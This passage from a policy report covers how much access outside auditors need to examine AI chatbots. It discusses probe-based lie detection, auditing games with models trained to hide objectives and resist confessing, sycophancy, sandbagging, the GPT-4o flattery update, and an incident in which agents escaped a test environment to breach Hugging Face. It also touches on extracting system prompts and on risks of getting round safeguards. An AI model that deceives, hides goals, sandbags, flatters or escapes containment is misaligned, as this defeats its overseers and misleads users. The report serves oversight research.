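Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on the system's replies. They call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system, whatever its design, and shows how the system would behave in practice. But it shows behavior in practice only if auditors query the product people use, not just its API. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough, but neither team measured which questions need more access.

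### What researchers said they needed

Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied how researchers work to determine how much access a finding needs. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, they analysed 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023 and interviewed 12 researchers.

| Field | Papers | Papers that used only an API | Access the field relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
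| Evaluation (measuring abilities and safety) | 15 | 5 | Replies, and preferably fine-tuning |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 7 | 1 | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, gradients |
| Alignment (making models honest and helpful) | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, related models of different sizes |
| Interpretability (explaining how models work) | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing weights and activations |

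A model's replies were enough for many evaluations, but explaining a result required more information about the model. One author had published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed the model had been trained on human feedback. Several credible sources later told the author that it had not. The observations were still sound, but the explanation was useless. Better information about the model would have prevented the mistake, even without access to its weights.

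These counts partly reflect the access researchers could get. Researchers at private firms wrote 37 of the papers, mostly about models their own organisations had built. Seven interviewees, all academics, said access had determined which projects they took on. A doctoral student also told Bucknall and Trager that running enough queries for statistically significant results could get expensive.

### Trading access for data and computing power

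In 2024 *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed it as an open question which auditing methods each level of access makes possible. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the question by experiment. They stood in for the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor may see and tries to answer the audit question. They varied three resources:

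- **Access** began with the model's final answer. The next step added its raw score or word probabilities, and later steps added activations from its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. They started with the layer nearest the output and worked backwards.
- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

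They ran every combination 64 times from different random starting points and scored the probes on cases held back from training. They then drew contour lines through the combinations that scored equally well. If a probe with few queries and many layers scores the same as one with many queries and no layers, an auditor could substitute one for the other.

#### Estimating bias

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

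gap = |average for group A − average for group B|

A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

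The gap is in the model's outputs, so examining its internals would add little. The same should be true of Lumen's salary advice, so a researcher who can't yet distinguish the gap from chance should ask for more answers before asking for activations.

#### Catching a company that swaps answers

In another task, the auditor sent a query and a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a similar query, chosen because it produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell swapped responses from honest ones. This task also used small classifiers, this time 1,500 of them.

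Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the probe gives a random swapped response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

Probes that saw only the final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. A yes or no alone contains no information about the input that produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with every layer, the average was about 0.69, so the probes ranked about three in ten pairs wrongly. That average includes probes with very little data, and those with more did better.

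This is the strongest evidence in the study for deeper access, because no number of queries could replace it. But a company willing to swap answers might also fake the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder, since the fakes would have to be consistent across many layers, but they didn't test it.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four language models whose weights anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and a hidden instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

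Probes without access to hidden layers averaged about 0.73 with 100 transcripts and 0.90 with 3,000. Probes with access to one hidden layer reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. The useful layer was the one nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The value of access also depended on the model. Probes that read only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A regulator who set an access standard by testing Gemma would have underestimated how much access an auditor of the Mistral model needed.

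With all the data and every layer, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changed its usual answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47). More training transcripts made most of the hidden-layer probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive. That instruction would be absent when a chatbot misleads a user without being told to.

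An auditor with access to activations could therefore report a score of 0.99 and still miss the lies that matter most, because nobody had collected examples of them.

#### How far the results reach

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers, so they were far smaller than any chatbot. The lie test used large models, but only open ones answering benchmark questions. None of the tasks involved flattery or a long conversation, and the team did not test access to weights or training data. Better methods might also get more out of the same resources. The broad pattern, that the most useful resource depends on the question, is more likely than any of the figures to hold for commercial products.

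Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify data and computing power as well as access. California's governor signed SB 1119, the companion-chatbot bill, in September 2026, according to their references. Officials writing audit rules for such a law could set a minimum number of conversations, which might matter more than a right to see activations in audits for ordinary flattery.

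Collecting a large number of conversations is hard for outside researchers. Suppose a team wants 3,000 conversations of 20 turns each through a chat app, and keeps to the limit that Wang and colleagues set themselves, 150 queries in three hours. It would need to send 60,000 messages, which would take 1,200 hours, or 50 days without a break. That team would benefit more from permission to automate the app than from any access to the model's internals.

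### Looking for something nobody has described

In all three tasks the auditor knew what to look for, unlike in a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues set up in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams of auditors to find out what was wrong. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

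*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the team limited to the API failed, whereas a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. This is good evidence that deeper access can decide whether an audit succeeds. But results from so few teams can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, and an auditor could in principle find a hidden objective by searching the training data without examining the model's activations.

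Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, replaced the teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They trained language models to show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, encouraging emotional attachment and deferring to users who are wrong. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models in total. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses.

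With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58% without reading the model's internals. In the most successful one, a second model wrote many fragments of plain text for the audited model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models that were easiest to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

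Part of the trouble was false leads. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model often reported faults it did not have, and the agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with that tool. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) argues more generally that access is not the same as usable evidence.

The results for behavioural harm are fairly encouraging. The agent reliably found flattery and emotional bonding through chat, because the models showed them in ordinary replies. It found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs through chat, but in 41 with summaries of longer test conversations.

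Behaviour aimed at particular people was harder to find. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. A tool that had the model write the user's messages instead of its own worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent where to look. The same method might reveal a group of users whom a real chatbot flatters, but it requires control over the raw text the model receives, which a chat app doesn't provide.

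The main results come from versions of one open model altered by narrow training, which may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of activations. Replies are also not enough when a model hides an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging.

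### Documents and time

Some questions about a chatbot concern the company that makes it. If Lumen became more flattering after an update, researchers couldn't tell from its weights whether staff had seen the problem in testing and released the update anyway, but they might be able to tell from internal test results.

Charnock and colleagues divide the information an evaluator could receive into four kinds: training data, the set-up of the deployed system, internal evaluations and safety measures. Each can be disclosed in more or less detail. For internal evaluations, the least detailed disclosure is a brief statement about the results. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include whole reports and transcripts. Apollo Research worried that Claude Sonnet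 4.5 might have scored low for deception because it recognised the tests. An outsider could not judge a concern like that from a brief assurance, but transcripts could help.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. These evaluators can use existing tests but usually lack time to design new ones or rerun those that failed. Even the 20 business days in the EU code, about 28 calendar days, would be too short for some behavioural work, such as the 30-day conversations about escalating delusions. A longer evaluation risks producing findings about a version nobody uses, because the company may change the model before release.

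Access, documents and time can partly make up for one another. An evaluator who can read log-probabilities needs fewer samples for the same precision, and one who has the company's test reports spends less time repeating those tests. But extensive documentation is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read it. Charnock and colleagues doubt that any of the three can fully replace the others. A backdoor may be very hard to find from the model's replies, even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset.

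An investigation in August 2026 was short of several of these at once. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, for METR, in six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not rerun it to test their explanations, however good the records were.

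Records are the best way to explain a single past event. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what a business that deploys someone else's model can examine after an incident, including logs, the system prompt in use at the time and traces of tool calls. The maker of a companion app could often use these to work out why a user got a particular reply, without ever seeing the model's weights.

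A company's own records cannot fully show how a chatbot has affected its users. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that studying a model's impact requires data from sources other than its developer. Vadlamani and colleagues add that users and outside researchers often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

The least access likely to answer a question about Lumen ranges from an ordinary account to the company's private files. Experiments that varied access support the levels given for the questions on salaries, unsuspected groups, lies and swapped responses. The levels for the other questions follow from what each kind of access includes.

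| Question about Lumen | Least access likely to answer it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can it affirm a delusion at all? | The app and one saved conversation | Gives no idea how often |
| How often does it do so in one type of conversation? | Automated use of the app, with enough trials | Simulated users may differ from real ones |
| Does it suggest lower salaries to women? | Several hundred answers for each group | Doesn't explain the cause |
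| Did the model or a filter produce a cautious reply? | A switch that turns the filters off | The router may pick a different model on the second try |
| Does it flatter some group nobody has thought to test? | Control over the raw text the model receives | Tested on altered versions of an open model |
| Is a particular reply a lie? | Activations from the layer nearest the output | Unreliable for new kinds of lie |
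| Did the company swap the responses it gave an auditor? | Raw scores, and preferably several hidden layers | Tested only on small classifiers |
| Why did one user get a certain reply last March? | The conversation log, system prompt and tool records | The company may not have kept them |
| Did a change in training make it more flattering? | Training records and the versions before and after | Companies often withdraw old versions |
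| Did the company know before release? | Internal test results and interviews with staff | The files may be incomplete |
| Have users come to harm? | Data from users or health services | Hard to separate from other causes |

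## At what level changes to a system's behaviour can be inspected

A policy update is any change that alters how a deployed system behaves. Outsiders could in principle examine one at six levels, but companies make only some of these visible.

| Level | What it reveals | What it misses | Can an outsider verify it? | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | What the company wants | Whether the product complies | The text, yes; compliance, only by testing | Low |
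| Deployed instructions | Standing orders the model receives | Habits learned in training | Partly, through leaked prompts | Low to moderate |
| Filters and routing | What the system blocks and which model answers | How the chosen model behaves | Effects only | Moderate to high, since attackers could use the details |
| Training choices | What the company rewarded | What the model learned as a result | Only with company records | High |
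| Model internals | What changed inside the model | How often the change affects users | Only with both sets of weights | Highest |
| Measured behaviour | What the product does | The cause, and anything nobody tested | Yes, with results from before and after | Low |

The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy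 in GPT‑4o*.

### Published rules

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Old versions, such as the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), stay online under their dates. The company put the text in the public domain in February 2025, when OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision. It also keeps the source in a public repository, so anyone can compare two versions line by line.

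OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in the version of 29 October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, noticed that OpenAI had also moved a principle about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to a level that users can explicitly override. That could matter to someone who gives an AI agent access to their files. Mowshowitz regretted the move, but included an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it changed little in practice, given what users could already do.

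Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A change to a rule may be easier for an outsider to test than a change to a description of good character. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that other developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

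The rules show what a company is aiming for. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it covers the model but not the whole product. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour from the present to three months ahead. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the October 2026 version came out, the company admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

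Sometimes a system's behaviour changes before the published guidance does. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec on 27 October. A researcher who used the Model Spec's history to date the change in ChatGPT's answers would have dated it more than three weeks too late.

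Outsiders can test whether a model follows its developer's published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) split such rules into more than 100 separate statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developer's own model judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, they found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. They deliberately set a low standard, since a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own judge. However, a judge model with the same tendency to flatter as the model being tested would miss some of the flattery in its replies.

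None of this would have given warning of the GPT-4o update. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and ChatGPT became more sycophantic anyway.

### Deployed instructions

Editing the system prompt takes minutes and can affect every user at once. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where readers can see each edit to the published text.

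The GitHub record of Grok's instructions proved useful in July. Readers found a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI deleted the line. A few days later, xAI explained more fully that an update to code upstream of the bot had let outdated code influence it for 16 hours. Someone who followed only the GitHub page would have found a plausible cause but missed the upstream update.

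Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that the company uses it, and this applies to Anthropic's published prompts too. An outsider can try to trick the chatbot into revealing its instructions, but the company's terms may forbid that, and the chatbot may reproduce the instructions inaccurately.

Still, Anthropic and xAI have both published system prompts, which suggests that a company can do so without giving away much of commercial value. OpenAI has been more guarded. When it rewrote the personality section of GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt in January 2026, its release note described the intended effect, a "more conversational" tone, but did not include the text. OpenAI promises in its Model Spec never to intentionally use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the prompts.

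During the GPT-4o episode, outsiders obtained the system prompts through a leak. Willison (2025) compared the versions from before and after the Sunday night repair. The old prompt contained the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one contained an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee had publicly blamed the system message, but OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap while it restored the old model. The comparison was accurate, but relying on it alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the cause.

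### Filters and routing

A change in routing can change an answer even when the models and their instructions stay the same. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of slower reasoning models. It said GPT-5 Instant now handled these conversations equally well. A person in distress might have noticed only that replies came faster.

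Settings can also change by accident. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 and unintentionally shortened a third, the "Extended" setting for people who wanted more thorough answers. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later.

An update may not reach every user. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of the company's notices, includes one from 29 October 2026 about making GPT-6 less flattering. The change applied to people on the free and Go plans and to those using ChatGPT without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over once they reach their message limit, so a tester with a new Plus subscription would have found no change before reaching that limit. OpenAI published its new Model Spec the same day, so the same rules covered people who got the change and people who didn't.

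Filter logs can give the company early warning. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Outsiders can't see those flag counts. Companies have good reason to keep a filter's exact thresholds secret, since attackers would aim just below them. A dated list of routing changes would be much less useful to an attacker, and researchers could match it against changes in the answers they collect.

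OpenAI does not attribute the GPT-4o problem to a filter or router in either of its accounts, and a filter built to catch dangerous content would be unlikely to block flattery. Memory may have contributed. The update changed when ChatGPT saved memories, and OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Training choices

In the last stages of training, the model writes replies to a prompt and the company's software scores them. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores, called reward signals, come from several sources. At OpenAI they reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. When a question has no single right answer, a company may use a grading rubric, which awards points for meeting each of several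 written criteria. The relative weight of the signals shapes how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

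An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours candour when users' ratings carry 20% of the weight, but it favours flattery when they carry 40%. Two teams could each test a change that shifted 20% of the weight to ratings on its own and see no harm. The flattery would appear only when the company combined the changes.

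An auditor who saw the new signal might have asked for a sycophancy test, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. But OpenAI's staff knew about the signal, had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and still released the update. The update generally did well on the company's standard tests. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

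Users seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

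Access to the training records would therefore not have guaranteed that an auditor caught the problem. But auditors can check some promises only with those records. The Model Spec includes a commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or time spent in the app for its own sake. An auditor might struggle to tell a chatbot trained to keep people talking from one trained to be good company, but the reward signals could show which its maker intended.

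These records are sensitive because competitors could use them as a recipe. They are also hard to verify, since repeating the training to check a signal's claimed effect could be very expensive. The public explanation of the GPT-4o update depends on OpenAI's own statements. In its first account, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It identified the new reward signal three days later.

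### Comparing the insides of two versions

Comparing two sets of weights number by number tells an auditor very little, because retraining can alter billions of them and hardly any mean anything alone. Researchers usually compare activations instead. One method uses a crosscoder, a small neural network trained to describe both versions in the same terms:

1. The researchers run the same text through the old and new versions and record the activations at a matching stage in each.
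2. They train the crosscoder to rebuild both sets of activations from a shared list of features, using only a few features for any piece of text. Every feature has two directions, which are lists of numbers showing how it appears in the old version and in the new one.
3. They compare the two directions. If a feature's direction has a length of 0.1 in the old version and 1.9 in the new, the new version accounts for 95% of the total (1.9 ÷ 2.0). The update probably created or greatly strengthened that feature. A share near 50% means that the feature is about equally strong in both.
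4. They read passages that activate the feature to work out what it represents.
5. They add the direction to a model's activations, or remove it, and watch whether the behaviour changes. This test, called steering, shows whether the feature helps cause the behaviour or merely accompanies it.

Ordinary crosscoders often miss the effects of narrow training, which changes only a small part of what a model does. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adjusted the method to prioritise directions that differ between the two versions of a model. They tested it on 10 models trained to have a known peculiarity, such as believing false facts or playing a game with a forbidden word. It reliably found directions that caused the trained behaviour, and the team could use them to reduce that behaviour. It did better than other methods that break activations into features, but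 only as well as simpler methods that don't.

The two versions can have different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different companies, including a Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model from Alibaba, using 100 million pairs of activations from matched text. A similar technique might help an auditor when a company replaces a model with one of a different design.

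A simpler approach works when the auditor already suspects sycophancy. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy by subtracting a model's average activations when it wasn't sycophantic from its average activations when it was. When they trained the model further, the shift in its activations along that direction closely tracked how sycophantic it became. In principle, a company could measure this shift before every launch without showing the new model to any users.

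It's unclear how well any of this would have worked on GPT-4o. Kassem and colleagues used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each with one planted peculiarity. A commercial update combines many changes, so a crosscoder might turn up a long list of altered features, most of them harmless. OpenAI's accounts mention no comparison of internals, and outsiders could not have made one without the weights of both versions. The company could run the analysis and publish the list of changed features, but readers would have to trust that it was complete.

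### Measured behaviour

An outsider can learn what an update did by giving the old and new versions the same conversations and scoring the replies. Users did a crude version of this with GPT-4o by sharing its strangest answers. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* recounts an example involving a choice between a favourite kitchen appliance and the safety of five animals. On 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on X that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying".

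A research group that already ran a daily flattery test on ChatGPT might have found the problem on the first day, if it had results from before 24 April for comparison and enough repeated trials to rule out chance. It would have had little help from OpenAI, whose note of 25 April described the new version as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". The company later conceded that its notes had lacked detail and promised to announce even subtle updates.

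Finding the flattery before launch would have required access to the unreleased model and a suitable test. An invited tester with black-box access and a few days could probably have found it, because the fault showed in ordinary replies. After launch, anyone with an account could catch it. The other levels would have been less useful to an outsider. The rules hadn't changed in a way that explained the flattery, the leaked prompts suggested the wrong cause, and the filters and router seem to have played no part. The training records might have raised suspicion, and comparing internals might have confirmed it, though nobody had demonstrated that on a commercial model of that size.

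Measuring behaviour helps only if the tester measures the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test also measured how GPT-4o behaved with real users, but it recorded whether they were pleased, and flattery pleases people. The company has since committed to treating personality and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

### Approving a class of changes in advance

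Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem. Software that reads scans can improve with retraining, but a full review of every new version would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The plan has three parts:

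- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result against criteria fixed in advance, and deliver the update to users.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both one at a time and in combination, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

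Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might cover retraining the software to work with new brands of scanner, provided that it still detected at least 92% of strokes in a fresh set of scans and raised no more false alarms than before. The company could release an update under the plan, without another application, only if it met both conditions. Teaching the software to look for tumours would give it a new purpose, so that change would need a separate review.

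A chatbot company could write a similar plan for changes to its product's personality. The maker of the invented chatbot Lumen might commit to running a fixed set of long conversations before any change to tone, reward signals or memory, and to cancelling the release if the new version affirmed delusions more often. Outside reviewers would examine the test once and then check its results for each update, without needing to see the reward weights every time.

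Such a plan could have helped with GPT-4o. OpenAI's staff had already identified possible harm from a more agreeable personality, and an impact assessment would have required the company to consider it, along with the combined effect of changes that looked safe separately. But a plan can only include tests for harms that somebody foresees, and a general-purpose chatbot can go wrong in far more ways than a stroke detector.

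The FDA also has leverage that chatbot reviewers lack. A manufacturer needs the agency's authorisation to sell a device and must keep records that inspectors can read, whereas an American chatbot company can make its product friendlier without permission. A voluntary plan would still give outsiders a precise commitment to check if the company published its criteria.

### Which level outsiders should rely on

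Companies tend to favour publishing rules. OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature" and gives them something concrete to criticise. Details such as the training recipe may change even when the intended behaviour does not. The GPT-4o episode supports part of this argument, because the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and so nobody had to debate whether OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be so agreeable. But publishing rules also requires the least from a company, and outsiders must find out for themselves whether the product follows the rules.

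Many auditors want to see how the company produced a system's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues seek access to training processes and model internals, with the amount depending on the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide. The case for this access is strong when the question is about cause, motive or what a company knew. Someone investigating whether a chatbot maker had rewarded emotional dependence would learn more from the reward signals used in training than from reading more of the chatbot's conversations.

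Others focus on the deployed product. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after release, so auditors should keep checking whether a system stays within agreed limits as it and its users change. This requires agreement on the limits first. They cite COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. An auditing tool later supported both claims, because the two sides had used different definitions of fairness.

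For flattery and similar harms, regular testing of the live product is the best starting point for outsiders. It can catch a fault whatever the cause, and it requires the company to reveal very little. Published rules give testers a standard to measure against, and a dated log of changes to prompts, routing and models would show them when to test. Access to training records is worth pushing for once the tests find something the company can't or won't explain, or when the company has made a promise about its motives that no conversation with the chatbot could confirm.

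## Whether a sandbox can be both secure and true to the product

A controlled sandbox would let researchers work on a copy of the product, where they could switch off filters, swap the model or replay a conversation under last month's instructions. They cannot do any of this in the live product. The company needs the copy to be secure and the researchers need it to behave like the product, but several of the measures that make a sandbox more secure also make it less realistic.

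### A sandbox for Lumen

Suppose the maker of Lumen, the invented chatbot, lets a university team investigate why the app sometimes agrees when a user says the neighbours are sending messages through the radio. The team gets a copy of the whole system, including the router, filters and memory, and can switch each part on or off. Seven controls would make this access reasonably safe, though each has a drawback.

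| Control | Risk it addresses | Possible cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy, separate from the live service | Testers disrupt the product or reach its users | The copy falls behind the product |
| Identity checks and hardware login keys | An impostor or a thief with a stolen password gets in | People without an institution may not qualify |
| Logging | Misuse goes unnoticed | The company can read the tests |
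| Query limits | Someone collects enough replies to train a rival model | Rare failures may never appear |
| Invented users, or real ones who have agreed | Private conversations leak | These users may be unlike the people most at risk |
| Checks on what leaves | Weights, private data or dangerous instructions get out | Researchers may lose transcripts they need as evidence |
| An end date | Forgotten accounts stay open for someone to exploit | Slow harms may not have time to develop |

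The query limit should depend on the research question. If Lumen's maker allowed 10,000 messages, the team could run 500 conversations of 20 turns. If it found no failures, it could say only that the failure rate was probably below 0.6%. The company could instead set a higher limit and watch for patterns that look like copying.

Real chats would be the best evidence of how people use Lumen, but researchers may not need to read them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outsiders used software from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, to study private viewing data from the video platform Dailymotion. A chatbot company could answer questions about its chats in a similar way, releasing only counts.

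Even counts can reveal something about a person. The Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot that added random noise to each count and hid any result below five. The noise followed a rule called differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. At the pilot's setting (ε = 1), a count that each person can change by at most one would stay within 3 of the true figure about 95% of the time. The noise would barely affect the rate if 184 of 3,000 Lumen users had received a dangerous reply, but if only four had, the count would be hidden from the researchers.

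### Which kinds of access carry which risks

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts for their May 2026 RUSI report, mainly through three online workshops that included staff from AI companies. They name seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, getting round its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that outlasts the project. A matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are its ratings for five of the seven, with a dash where the risk does not apply:

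| Access | Theft | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading replies | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| System prompts and settings | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
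| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Changing the internals is the most dangerous kind overall. Asking questions is among the least dangerous, and is rated "high" only for getting round safeguards, which any customer can already attempt on a public product. A study of flattery that needs only conversations therefore adds little to the risks the company already runs.

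To guard against theft, the report also recommends secure enclaves, environments that block downloads, and screening of the testers' staff. To keep access from outlasting the project, it recommends login details that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts. The developer alone is responsible for the technical controls, and shares responsibility with the evaluator for all but one of the other controls.

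Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Few of the incidents they cite involved outside testers. In one that did, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A sandbox that blocked downloads would have prevented that kind of leak.

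Google supported the study, and the seven risks are ones a developer would worry about. None is specifically about the privacy of people whose chats a tester might read, so a sandbox containing real conversations would need extra rules.

### What each side wants to hide

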